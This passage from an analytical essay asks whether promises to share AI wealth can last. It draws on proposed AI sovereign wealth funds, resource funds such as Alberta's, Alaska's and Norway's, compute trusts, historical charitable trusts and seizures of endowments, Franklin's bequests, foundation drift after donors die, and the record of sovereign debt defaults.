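A donation avoids the fight over compulsion, and Altman says he wants one so that Americans can share in AI's gains. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises other possible motives, including government contracts and friendlier relations with President Trump. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want protection from regulation and competition. Whatever the motive, a government with a stake gains a financial reason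 to help these companies grow, even though it is supposed to regulate them, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out.

Zuckerman also reports that economists warn the United States would have to borrow to build a fund, because it runs a deficit. This is a good objection to buying shares, but a weaker one to accepting them as a gift.

The deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published in late August, reported that the White House discussions had produced no public details as of July. Officials had also considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the government's new investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Each child would own the shares personally, which seems safer than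 a fund that Congress controls.

### Benefit-sharing or expropriation?

In his op-ed, Sanders calls on the public to "reclaim" AI, and the bill's findings state that a few oligarchs essentially stole the creative work that AI learned from. If that is right, the bill returns property to the people who made it. To a shareholder who paid full price for the stock, the bill is expropriation, because the state would take half the stock's value without compensation. Sanders and the shareholder disagree about who owned the wealth in the first place, and the fund's design cannot settle that.

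Billionaires would lose, but so would pension savers, who own shares in many of these companies. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would also fall from 22.5% to about 11%, so one promise to share benefits would partly replace another.

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, perhaps because American courts seldom treat a tax as a taking of property that requires compensation. But this tax looks more like a transfer of ownership than most taxes do.

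If the companies lost in court, the public would own the shares. But a later Congress could return them to the companies or sell them cheaply to friends of the government, and it would need only another ordinary law to do so.

### What happened to earlier funds

The Canadian province of Alberta set up its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976 and at first paid in 30% of its revenue from oil and other non-renewable resources. The government halved that share in the early 1980s and ended regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices had collapsed. It also spent most of the fund's investment income. The fund held about C$12.7 billion in 1987 and about C$30 billion in 2025, roughly the same amount after inflation. No money was stolen, and Albertans of the time enjoyed low taxes and well-funded services, but later Albertans lost out on what might have been a fund more like Norway's.

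Chad stopped paying in and also spent what it had saved. In 1999, to win World Bank support for an oil pipeline, it passed a law reserving 10% of its royalties and dividends from the project for future generations. Oil exports did not begin until 2003. In December 2005, less than seven years after the law passed, Chad's parliament abolished the fund, which held about $36 million, and made security one of the priorities for oil spending. The World Bank suspended $124 million in loans and had Chad's oil account in London frozen, but settled for a compromise a few months later. In 2008 Chad repaid the Bank early and the arrangement ended.

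Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, put phosphate royalties into a trust and then lost the money. The trust was worth more than A$1 billion around 1990, or over A$100,000 a person. Its managers bought hotels and office towers, and the government borrowed heavily against the assets. An adviser also persuaded the government to back a West End musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks in 1993. By 2004 creditors had put receivers in charge of the main properties. Nauru failed to protect the money it had saved, and a stricter rule about deposits or payouts probably would not have helped. When Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015, it gave foreign donors seats on the committee that runs the fund.

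Giving each citizen an account may not keep the money safe, since safekeeping also failed in Argentina, where millions of people owned separate pension accounts. From 1994 Argentine workers could save for retirement in private accounts, and the money legally belonged to them, not to the firms managing it. In October 2008, during the global financial crisis, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed moving all of it into the state pension system, and Congress agreed within about a month. The state took over roughly $25 billion to $30 billion from some 9.5 million people. Supporters called this a rescue, because the accounts had lost value and carried high fees, and savers got credit towards a state pension in return. Critics noted that the government had large debts falling due. Either way, the assets survived, but savers no longer owned them and instead held a claim on the government.

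Alaska's only trouble has been with paying the dividend. In 2016, when the state had a large deficit after oil prices fell again, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the legal dividend formula was binding. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously sided with the state. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the fund's earnings are like other public money, so the legislature has to appropriate them each year and the governor can veto the appropriation.

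The legislature has since decided the amount each year, and it has varied a lot. The findings in Sanders's bill list dividends of $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth over $3,000 today. Starting from 1982 makes the decline look larger, though, because the 1983 dividend was only $386. The fund has grown to over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan. Most of what it pays out now goes to state services, so residents still benefit, but not in the form many of them thought the law had promised.

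Sanders's bill has the same weakness. It authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund each year but does not itself appropriate anything, so a later Congress could cut dividends, or pay none, without repealing the law.

Norway's fund has so far avoided all of these failures. According to Zuckerman, it holds well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 for each citizen. Norway had advantages that are hard to copy, including a competent civil service and a government that could already pay its bills when the oil money arrived. The fund is also only 36 years old, and a promise with a 2% chance of failing each year would have nearly an even chance of lasting that long.

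These cases don't give a failure rate, because people mostly write about the disasters and about Norway, and there are about 100 major sovereign wealth funds in 67 countries, according to the summary of Sanders's bill. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are too different from resource industries for the comparison to work. One difference seems important. An oil field stays where it is, and the state often owns it from the start, while an AI company's staff and software can leave. That would make it harder to get money into an AI fund than it was for Norway's fund. The problems of keeping the money safe and paying it out look much the same.

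### Computing power in trust

A fund could hold computing power instead of money. On a podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested that "universal basic compute" might make more sense than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, which they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research. In 2025 he described a version in which everyone on Earth would get an equal share of part of the world's yearly AI output, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Neither suggestion included a legal structure or a body to run it.

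More modest schemes have made more progress. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global AI fund to which governments and companies could donate computing time as well as money. The same year, the United States began a pilot that gives researchers access to computers and AI models from public agencies and private companies. These schemes provide access for particular projects. A compute trust, which would hold computing power, or the right to use it, on behalf of a lasting group of beneficiaries, still seems to be only an idea.

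Giving people a share of computing power is attractive because the share might keep its value even if wages fall. If machines did most of the work, the right to run them would be a bit like owning farmland in an agricultural economy.

Unlike farmland, chips need to be replaced every few years. Suppose a trust buys $1 billion of chips and wants to serve its beneficiaries for 300 years. Cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. If each set of chips lasts six years, the trust will need 50 sets. Chips also become outdated while they still work. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 35% a year, roughly the recent trend, $1 billion will buy about six times as much after six years. The original chips, even in perfect condition, would then provide only as much computing power as $165 million of new ones. After 12 years, the figure would be $27 million.

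To spend $1 billion on new chips every six years indefinitely, the trust would need to start with about $3.8 billion in other investments, assuming they earned 4% a year after inflation. At that rate, they would grow by about $1 billion in six years. Almost four-fifths of the trust's assets would therefore be something other than chips, even before setting aside money for electricity and buildings.

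Alternatively, the trust could own a claim on future capacity and leave the buying to someone else. A data-centre company might promise the trust 1% of the computing power it ran each year. The trust should insist on a share rather than a fixed amount. At the same 35% rate of improvement, computation that costs $1,000 today would cost about $2.50 in 20 years, so a fixed amount would lose value faster than money does during most periods of inflation. A share would keep up with the technology for as long as the company kept building. The trust would need terms to stop the company from putting its new data centres in a separate subsidiary not bound by the promise.

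The company running the data centre, or whoever supplied its electricity, could still switch the capacity off within minutes. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara had paid for the services and was operating legally in India. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A trust for people in poor countries might not be able to sue so quickly, or in a court that the supplier had any reason to obey.

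Governments can also intervene. NBC Palm Springs reports that American export controls delayed the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 until the government lifted the controls. Similar controls would work against a trust with beneficiaries abroad, even if the trust kept its legal title. Altman's version could also fail if the company stopped offering its model, because a slice of that model would then be worthless. A trust could spread its claims over several operators and countries, but nearly all the most advanced AI chips currently come from factories in Taiwan, so those operators could all run short of chips at once.

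## Trusts and endowments

A compute trust would take its legal form from the charitable trust, which people have used since the Middle Ages to leave money to strangers not yet born. A few medieval endowments still pay out today, but governments seized many of the others.

### How a trust outlives its founder

In September 1224 nine Franciscan friars landed at Dover. They needed somewhere to sleep, but their vows forbade them to own property, either individually or as a group. According to Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts*, donors instead gave land to a town, which held the legal title while the friars used the land. A modern trust divides ownership in the same way. Trustees hold the assets and must manage them for the beneficiaries.

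Because the founder no longer owns the assets, the founder's heirs and creditors usually can't claim them. New trustees can replace old ones, and a court can appoint them if nobody else has the authority. A court had to do this for the trust Benjamin Franklin left to Boston in 1790. Its managers were three ministers and the town's selectmen, who were elected to run the town. Boston became a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen, so the aldermen took over. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* recounts that the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled in 1903 that the aldermen had no powers over the fund, and appointed nine managers in 1904. The aldermen had helped run the trust without authority for eighty years, but it still had a legal owner because the city was the same legal body as the old town, as the court had held in 1898.

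A private trust has particular beneficiaries who can sue to enforce it. A charitable trust usually benefits an open-ended group, such as the poor of a town, so the attorney general has to enforce it for them. In *John E. Nickols v. Commissioners of Middlesex County* (1960), local taxpayers tried to enforce the terms on which donors had given land around Walden Pond to Massachusetts. The state's Supreme Judicial Court held that citizens could not bring such a case under the court's general powers unless the attorney general joined or authorised it.

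Enforcement has long been a problem. An English statute of 1601 complained of fraud, breach of trust and negligence by people holding charitable property, and set up a procedure for investigating them. The legal basis of charitable trusts has also been uncertain at times. After independence, many American states repealed the 1601 statute along with other English laws, for reasons that had little to do with charity. In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court held that this made charitable trusts invalid in those states. Historians then found records of such trusts from centuries before 1601, and in 1844 the Court accepted that charitable trusts did not need the statute.

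Under the doctrine of cy-près, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court can choose a similar purpose for a trust if the original becomes impossible or illegal. Thomas Betton, an eighteenth-century London merchant, left part of his estate to ransom British captives enslaved in North Africa and Turkey. By the 1830s there was almost nobody left to ransom and the money was accumulating, so the English courts redirected the surplus to charity schools. The new purpose was not very similar to the original, but Betton had also left some of his money to charity schools.

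Legislatures can replace this test. LexBlog's *In re Tr. B Under Agreement of Richard H. Wells* describes a 2024 ruling on a Pennsylvania statute that lets courts end charitable trusts that cost too much to run. The court has to compare the burden of keeping the trust separate with the charitable benefits, and it doesn't consider the founder's intentions.

### The seizures

Courts and attorneys general protect a trust from its trustees, its founder's relatives and its neighbours. They offer much less protection against the state, because they are part of it.

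In 1535 Henry VIII's officials surveyed the income of the church in England and Wales. The monasteries had around £136,000 a year, more than the Crown's ordinary income. Historians' estimates of their share of English land range from about a sixth to a third. Henry had recently broken with the Pope, which removed the monasteries' most powerful defender. Between 1536 and 1540 he closed all of them, more than 800 houses.

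Most monks who surrendered their houses received a pension for life as partial compensation, typically £5 or £6 a year, about what a poor parish priest earned. Nuns got less, and friars usually got nothing. People who had relied on the monasteries for alms, lodging or nursing had no claim to compensation.

Henry sold much of the land within a few years to pay for wars, and the sales made the seizure very hard to undo. His Catholic daughter Mary, who came to the throne in 1553, refounded a handful of monasteries. But Parliament would not restore the Pope's authority until he agreed that the buyers could keep the land.

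Chantries were smaller endowments that paid a priest to say masses for the founder's soul, and many of the priests also taught children. An act of 1547 gave the Crown more than 2,000 chantries and similar endowments, on the ground that praying for the dead was superstition. The Crown was also short of money for a war in Scotland. It gave the priests pensions and promised to keep the schools going. In many cases, though, it kept a school's expropriated land and paid the schoolmaster a fixed salary instead, which rapid inflation then eroded.

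France's revolutionary assembly promised the clergy more generous compensation. In 1789 the government was close to bankruptcy and about half of its spending went on debt, while the church owned somewhere between 6% and 10% of the land. On 2 November the assembly voted by 568 to 346 to put church property "at the disposal of the nation". In return the nation would pay the clergy and look after the poor. Parish priests would get at least 1,200 livres a year, more than many of them had earned before.

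The state then issued paper money backed by the land, and printed so much of it that by 1796 it was almost worthless. In 1794 the government stopped paying the clergy altogether. Napoleon resumed the salaries after an 1801 agreement in which the Pope gave up the church's claim to the land, and the state paid them until 1905. Like the Argentine savers of 2008, the clergy had swapped an asset for a claim on the government, which stopped honoring it within five years.

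Islamic endowments, called waqfs, show how religious protection can work for centuries and then stop. The founder of a waqf dedicated property, usually land or buildings, to a purpose such as a mosque, school or fountain, in principle forever. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) that rich people founded waqfs largely to protect their wealth. Rulers often confiscated private property but were reluctant to take property considered sacred. A founder could become the waqf's manager, draw a salary from it and choose the next manager. In exchange, the founder had to pay for public services that the ruler would otherwise have had to provide or do without.

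The protection was never complete. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took over a large number of waqf villages to support his army, and after he died in 1481 his son gave many of them back. But it held well enough for an enormous amount of property to collect in waqfs. According to Kuran, they owned half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-nineteenth century, a third of Tunisia's in 1883 and three-quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923. (The Turkish figure seems very high, and records of land ownership from this period are poor.)

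By then states had the means and the motive to take the income. In Egypt, Muhammad Ali seized much of the waqf farmland in the 1810s and promised to support the mosques from his treasury. In 1826 the Ottoman government set up a ministry to run the large waqfs, collect their revenue and pay for their upkeep. The ministry also spent revenue on other things, and many of the buildings decayed. This was indirect expropriation, because the beneficiaries were still entitled to support but only to what the ministry chose to spend on them. Kuran adds that the waqfs were easy targets because their founders' fixed instructions stopped them from providing the services that growing cities needed.

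### What survived

Many medieval endowments failed without anyone seizing them. Historic England, the government's heritage adviser, estimates that England had about 800 hospitals by the mid-sixteenth century, and that another 300 had already fallen out of use. Most were closer to almshouses or hostels than to modern hospitals. By that estimate, more than a quarter had closed before the Crown began suppressing them. Some of the 300 had served lepers and lost their purpose as leprosy became rare. The Crown suppressed about half of the hospitals by 1539 and many of the smaller ones after 1547, although some carried on as almshouses and a few still do. The hospitals were founded over more than four centuries, so these shares can't be converted directly into a yearly risk of failure.

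The Oxford and Cambridge colleges did much better. Merton College dates from 1264 and Peterhouse from 1284, and both still have endowments. The colleges were at risk in 1545, when an act allowed Henry VIII to dissolve them as well as chantries. Cambridge appealed to the queen, Catherine Parr, and Henry let three of the university's own academics survey its wealth. They reported that most of the colleges were spending more than they received. Henry left the colleges alone except for King's Hall and Michaelhouse, which ceased to exist when he merged them in 1546 as part of founding Trinity College.

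The colleges seem to have survived because they were useful and not especially rich. They trained the clergy and officials on whom the Crown relied, and their former students sat in Parliament and at court. The monasteries had a bigger income and fewer influential supporters. The Oxford colleges that belonged to religious orders closed when those orders were dissolved.

The colleges also had some protection against inflation. An act of 1576 required them to set at least a third of the rent in new leases in wheat and malt, or the cash value of those crops at current prices, so the rent rose with food prices. This early form of index-linking had a large effect because cash rents on long leases often stayed the same for generations.

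*The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (2021), by the economists Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner, is probably the best evidence on more recent returns. It uses the property records of four large Oxford and Cambridge colleges from 1901 to 1983, and estimates that their returns after inflation and costs ranged from about 2.3% a year on housing to 4.5% on farmland. A fund starting today is likely to earn somewhat less, because these figures exclude colleges that had lost their land centuries earlier.

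The founders might not be pleased. They paid for priests and scholars who would study theology and pray for their souls. The colleges stopped saying masses for them at the Reformation, and during the nineteenth century Parliament rewrote the colleges' statutes and opened most degrees and fellowships to people outside the Church of England. These changes amount to a large purpose drift by the definition used for benefit-sharing promises. The colleges kept their property throughout, partly because they were willing to change how they used it.

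### Franklin's two gifts

Franklin planned for his gifts to last 200 years. In 1789, he added a codicil to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He had started in business with a loan from two friends and wanted to help other young men in the same way. Each city was to lend the money at 5% interest, in sums of £15 to £60, to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and could find two people to guarantee the loan. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the principal each year, and the city would lend it out again.

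Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would spend £100,000 of that on public works and keep lending the rest, which would grow to £4,061,000 after another century. The city and the state would then divide the money and use it as they liked. He admitted that it might be "a vain Fancy" to expect all this to happen without interruption.

The first problem was a shortage of borrowers. *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, reports that almost all of Boston's money was out on loan in the first few years, but less than 6% by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866, and that the last loan to a craftsman was in 1886. Fewer young men served apprenticeships, and those who did had trouble finding guarantors. The managers put most of the money with an insurance company instead.

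Vierling (1923) calculated in *The Franklin Trust* that Franklin's Boston fund grew by about 4.5% a year in its first century, rather than the 5% Franklin had assumed. As a result, the fund held about $383,000 in 1891 instead of $638,000.

Franklin's descendants sued in 1891 and lost, but they delayed the division of the fund until 1894, when the managers paid $329,300 to the city treasurer. The city couldn't agree on what to do with it. Mental Floss' *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin* lists proposals for paying off debt, building a public bath house and adding a hall to the Public Garden. A technical school finally opened in 1908, with matching money from the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie.

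Fifty years later the school wanted the rest of the money, and in 1958 the Massachusetts legislature passed a law to end the trust early and hand it over, provided the state's highest court agreed. The managers, who also ran the school, argued that the trust's whole purpose was lending to craftsmen, which had become impossible. In 1960 the court refused, holding that Franklin had also meant to make a large gift to people living 200 years after him and that this could still happen. The court suggested that the fund's income could go to some charitable use in the meantime. It also noted that the managers had avoided asking for cy-près, where the school would have had to compete with other charities.

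The managers had also told the court that no modified version of the loan scheme was workable. The fund lent money to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss.

When the 200-year trust expired in 1991, the school tried again, arguing that the 1958 law still entitled it to the money. Nealon (1993) reported in the *Boston Globe* that the court had awarded the fund, by then nearly $5 million, to the state and the city, as Franklin had specified. The legislature then passed another law giving the money to the school anyway. This was legitimate, since Franklin had left the money for the state and the city to spend, but the litigation had lasted, on and off, for a century.

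Boston's fund was worth about $4.5 million on the 200th anniversary of Franklin's death, according to *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990), and Philadelphia's was worth about $2 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) compares their total of $6.5 million with the $36 million that Franklin forecast. American prices rose about fifteenfold over the two centuries, so each original gift of about $4,444 was equivalent to around $65,000 in 1990. Boston's fund was worth about 70 times that and Philadelphia's about 30 times, which implies real growth of 2.1% and 1.7% a year.

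However, those rates understate what Boston's investments earned, because they leave out the $329,300 that the managers paid out in 1894. The fund grew by about 4.5% a year before the payout, while prices ended the century roughly where they had begun. The $102,000 left after the payout grew by about 4% a year, but prices rose by nearly 3%, so the real return was only about 1%. Over the whole 200 years, the real return averaged a little under 3%. Someone planning a fund for the distant future should probably pay more attention to the difference between the two centuries' real returns than to the average, because that difference came almost entirely from inflation.

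By 1887 Boston's fund had about $328,000 and Philadelphia's about $71,000. Philadelphia's grew more slowly partly because its managers followed the original plan more closely. Alpha Architect (2015), an investment firm, notes that Philadelphia tried to keep lending to individuals while Boston tried to maximise its returns. Philadelphia's fund may therefore have been more useful to young tradesmen, despite being smaller. Yenawine thinks both cities gave up too easily on the loans, which he considers the point of the gift.

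### Holdeen and Burt

Franklin's example inspired Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer who wanted endowments to replace taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania, with terms of 500 to 1,000 years. Under the first, which was to end in 2444, the Unitarian church would receive one five-hundredth of the income after one year, two five-hundredths after two years, and so on. The trustees would reinvest the rest. The trusts began with modest sums and, by one estimate, held more than $12 million by the time a case about them reached Pennsylvania's highest court.

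In 1971, after Holdeen's death, the church sued for all the trusts' income. According to Mises Wire, the church argued that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money and give his descendants, who were to manage them, unimaginable power.

This is less silly than it sounds, but it depends on the rate of return. Holdeen's formula pays out about half of the income on average over the life of the trust. At a real return of 4% a year, $1 million in a 500-year trust would grow by a factor of exp(0.04 × 250), or about 22,000, to $22 billion. A thousand-year trust would grow by a factor of exp(0.04 × 500), to about $485 trillion, roughly four times the world's current annual output. At a 2% return, the thousand-year trust would reach only $22 billion. No investor has earned a steady 4% for a thousand years, and long before a trust came close, a government would have tried to seize its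 assets, as Henry VIII seized those of the monasteries.

In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that charities could save income only for a reasonable time, given the purpose of the trust. The court had rejected a 400-year accumulation in 1964, and it now found accumulations of 500 years or more unreasonable from the start. Holdeen had foreseen this, and his deeds gave the church any income that the trustees could not lawfully save. The church therefore received everything that had built up, and Pennsylvania received nothing.

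The trusts remained valid and went on paying the church. So a charity that can last forever may still be barred from accumulating its income forever. That could be a problem for any plan to invest AI wealth now and distribute it only when machines have replaced most human work. A fund that paid out something useful each year would probably be safer in court than one that saved everything for 2326.

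Private family trusts face a stricter limit. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a trust's property has to pass to its final owners within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, gave his children and grandchildren small allowances and withheld most of his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime, which was close to the longest delay the rule allowed. The heirs in line for the money in 2011 were 19 to 94 years old, according to ABA Journal's *Perpetuities Rule Finally Ends $100M Waiting Game for Lumber Baron's Heirs*.

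Twelve of the thirty people who applied for a share of Burt's trust received $100 million to $110 million between them. The trust had already lost some of its assets. All About Estates' *The Goose that Laid the Golden Egg* reports that $5 million in Minnesota leases went to Burt's children and grandchildren soon after he died, because Minnesota law didn't allow such a long trust, and that a later settlement cost nearly $750,000.

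Burt's trust faced no revolution, hostile king or missing borrowers, and American investors did extremely well over those 92 years. Yet $105 million in 2011 would buy only about as much as $8 million in 1919. Burt had been one of the eight richest Americans, according to CBS News' *Millionaire's heirs get inheritance after 92 yrs*, so the trust very likely lost most of its real value. Nobody who could spend the money had much influence over how the trustees invested it, and most of the heirs who would eventually benefit had not been born.

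### Drift, rigidity and the last living donor

Founders can guard against purpose drift by writing detailed instructions, but Franklin's instructions were so detailed that after 1886 nobody in Boston qualified for a loan. Kuran describes the same problem in waqfs. Their deeds could fix what the managers spent, whom they employed and which property they kept, and changing any of it generally needed a judge's approval. Judges who could approve changes could also take bribes to approve bad ones. Looser instructions make adaptation easier, but they also make it easier for managers to please themselves. (A founder can avoid some of this by setting an end date.)

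Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown University, tried to measure how foundation managers behave once no donor is alive to watch them. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle 2021) uses directories of large American foundations, which recorded whether each donor was still alive. The main sample covers about 6,200 foundations between 1960 and 1998. Because old foundations differ from young ones in many ways, Galle looked at what changed within each foundation when its last living donor died. The timing of a death is fairly random, and a foundation's size and mission are unlikely to change suddenly in the same year.

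When the last donor died, overhead, the share of spending that does not go on grants, rose by about 12%, or about two percentage points on an average of 16.5%. Payout, the share of assets given away each year, fell by about 7%, or 0.6 points on an average of 9.1%, and kept falling in the following years towards the 5% that American law requires. Galle's explanation is that managers like safe, comfortable jobs and a large endowment makes their jobs safer.

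Overhead may also rise because living donors do unpaid work that the foundation later has to hire someone to do. Galle answers that overhead also rose at foundations that were already paying their officers. He adds that going from two living donors to one had no detectable effect, although the foundation should lose just as much free labour. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall in overhead of about 23% to a rise of about 8%, but even the top of that range is below the 12% rise estimated for the last donor's death. Donors might also want high overhead after their deaths if their children are on the payroll. Galle can't rule this out but notes that overhead tends to be lower where donors have more control.

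In a smaller sample with better financial data, the rise in overhead was larger, about 23%, but the fall in payout was no longer statistically significant. The overhead result therefore seems fairly reliable, and the payout result less so.

A lower payout may suit a promise meant to last centuries. A foundation that gives away 9% a year and earns 4% after inflation shrinks by about 5% a year, so it loses half its real value in about 14 years. With a 5% payout, that would take about 70 years. Managers who spend more slowly may be serving themselves, but they are also keeping money for later beneficiaries. It would be more worrying if managers also departed from donors' wishes on things that are harder to measure, such as which causes to support, a possibility Galle raises but couldn't test.

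Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation, and Lorie Slutsky, president of the New York Community Trust, had already defended perpetual foundations against this sort of charge in *Foundations' Longevity Should Be Valued* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008). They argued that foundations don't routinely become stale or ignore their donors, and that problems such as poverty take many lifetimes to solve. They conceded that no research could settle the matter, and relied on three successes from their own experience, including the Franklin money in Philadelphia, which now pays for young people to learn trades. Because these hand-picked cases can't show what happens at a typical foundation, Galle's later data should count for more on overhead and payout. Neither side has much evidence beyond examples on whether foundations keep to their purposes.

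Another defence of perpetual foundations welcomes their drift. *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* argues that foundations which have outgrown their founders' views can act as a counterweight to living billionaires and give people from less privileged backgrounds some say over where the money goes. That may well be good for society, but it offers less reassurance that a particular promise will still be honoured, since managers who are free to improve on the founder's purpose could also abandon it.

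Berresford and Slutsky's most useful example is a bequest from Victor Heiser, a doctor who had come across leprosy in the Philippines and left money to the New York Community Trust to find a cure. The trust could normally spend only part of the fund each year, but his will allowed it to spend everything if it saw a chance of a major breakthrough. This left the timing to people who would know more than he did. From 1972 the trust made grants small enough to leave the principal intact. In 1996 researchers proposed mapping the genome of the bacterium that causes leprosy, and the trust used some of the principal to pay for it.

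## Government debt

Franklin and Holdeen gave their money to trustees and could not take it back. A government that promises its citizens a share of future AI income keeps the money until each payment falls due, and it can change the law before then. The closest historical match to this promise is a government bond, and economists have two centuries of good data on how often governments have paid.

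### A debtor that makes the law

If a company doesn't pay its debts, its creditors can ask a court to seize its assets. This seldom works against a government. During the First World War, the United States sold bonds that promised repayment in gold dollars of a fixed weight. In 1933 Congress cancelled all such promises, including the government's own, and in January 1934 President Roosevelt cut the dollar's gold content by 41%. A bondholder named John Perry sued for the difference. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to break the government's promise, but it awarded Perry nothing extra because he had not shown any loss.

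Foreign courts are not much more help, because governments are immune from many kinds of lawsuit and keep most of their property at home. Some American investors still hold bonds from the governments that ruled China before 1949. According to loveMONEY's *The oldest debts in history and the stories behind them*, American courts have consistently thrown out lawsuits over these bonds for lack of jurisdiction.

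Governments often default on their debts, but they rarely refuse to pay anything at all, even though little stops them from doing so.

### Two centuries of foreign bonds

In *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (2019), Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch tracked the monthly prices of 1,552 government bonds between 1815 and 2016. The bonds came from 91 countries, traded in London or New York, and promised payment in pounds or dollars. About three-quarters of the countries defaulted at least once. In the 1830s, in the 1870s and after the Great Depression, more than 40% of the bonds by value were in default.

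An investor who held all of these bonds would still have earned an average of 6.85% a year after inflation and default losses, or 5.78% compounded. British and American government bonds returned about 2.5% compounded. The difference came mostly from high interest payments. Between 1815 and 1973, losses in debt restructurings averaged about 1.2% a year, and investors still earned 6.5% on average.

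Investors lost money when governments defaulted, but they usually recovered it. Bonds returned 2.4% after inflation in the years when they were in default, against 6.1% in other years. Investors who bought during a default paid low prices, which probably raises the first figure. On average, someone who bought two years before a default had broken even four years after it. In the worst quarter of cases, investors had still not broken even after six years.

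The 6.85% average may be somewhat high, partly because it leaves out 1974 to 1994, when few such bonds existed and many poor countries defaulted on bank loans instead. An older study by Lindert and Morton, which Meyer and colleagues discuss, found a real return of only 2.5% for ten countries between 1850 and 1983, barely more than safe bonds paid. Russia and Turkey, which both had disastrous defaults, weigh heavily in a sample of ten. But in both studies, lenders as a group were at least compensated for the risk.

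That is less comforting for someone who depends on a single government. Over the years with data, Russian bonds returned 0.6% a year compounded, Chinese bonds lost 1.1% and Bolivian bonds lost 3.3%. An investor could spread money across dozens of countries so that gains on Brazilian bonds offset losses on Bolivian ones, but a citizen waiting for a share of AI income usually has only one government to rely on.

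### How much creditors lose

When a government can't or won't pay, it usually negotiates a restructuring, in which creditors swap their old claims for new ones on worse terms. Economists call the creditors' loss a "haircut" and calculate it as 1 minus the ratio of the new payments' present value to that of the old ones. Suppose a government owes $100 today and persuades its creditors to wait ten years without interest. At a discount rate of 8%, the new promise is worth $100 × exp(−0.08 × 10), or about $45, so the haircut is 55% even though the government still owes $100.

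*Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) covers 327 restructurings of government debt to foreign banks and bondholders since 1815. The average loss to creditors, or haircut, was 42%. In about half of the restructurings, the government didn't reduce the face value of the debt and only took longer to pay.

Many defaults needed several restructurings. Brazil went through six during its debt crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. The largest single haircut was 29%, but the combined loss over 13 years was about 47%. With losses combined this way, the 205 defaults in the data cost creditors 46% on average. A quarter of them cost less than 17%, and another quarter cost more than 79%.

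Only ten cases, about 3% of the restructurings, were total losses. Nine of those ten involved a revolution, a foreign intervention or annexation, or the break-up of an empire. Some of the ten may not have been total losses, since Meyer and colleagues report that one of them, Spain, settled after ten years with a 40% haircut.

A government that promises to share AI income is therefore much more likely to pay late or in part than to pay nothing. The average default lasted more than 20 years before 1870 and has lasted about eight years since 1970. Late payment would probably hurt the recipients more than it hurts investors, because a family that has lost its wages to automation and lives on the payment can't wait eight years for the money, as a bank can.

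First-time borrowers also treated their creditors worse, with a median haircut of 54%, compared with 36% for everyone else. Every government that promised a share of AI income would be doing so for the first time. This is only weak evidence against such promises, because just 28 cases involved first-time borrowers, and many of those borrowers were new, poor countries.

### France in 1797 and Russia in 1918

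France's revolutionary government paid off part of its debt with confiscated church land and ruined its paper currency in the process. In 1797 it was still short of money, and the finance minister, Dominique Ramel, cancelled most of the remaining debt. The state kept one-third of it on the books and repaid the other two-thirds in worthless paper, as Velde's *The French Public Debt in the Nineteenth Century* (2024) describes. Ramel wanted to "erase the consequences of past mistakes", according to Citéco's *Two-thirds bankruptcy in France*.

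Someone with 3,000 francs in 5% government annuities had been entitled to 150 francs a year and now got 50. Investors had little trust in the remaining third either. In 1802 French annuities yielded 11%, so an income of 50 francs a year would have sold for about 455 francs, or 15% of the original investment.

France kept its promise to pay the surviving third. From then until 1914, through several changes of regime, it defaulted only once more, in 1848, when it forced holders of short-term bills to take perpetual annuities instead. By 1914 the annuities yielded only 3.5%. France could keep paying partly because the church's land and the cancellation had helped cut its debt from 65% of national output in 1789 to about 10% in 1802.

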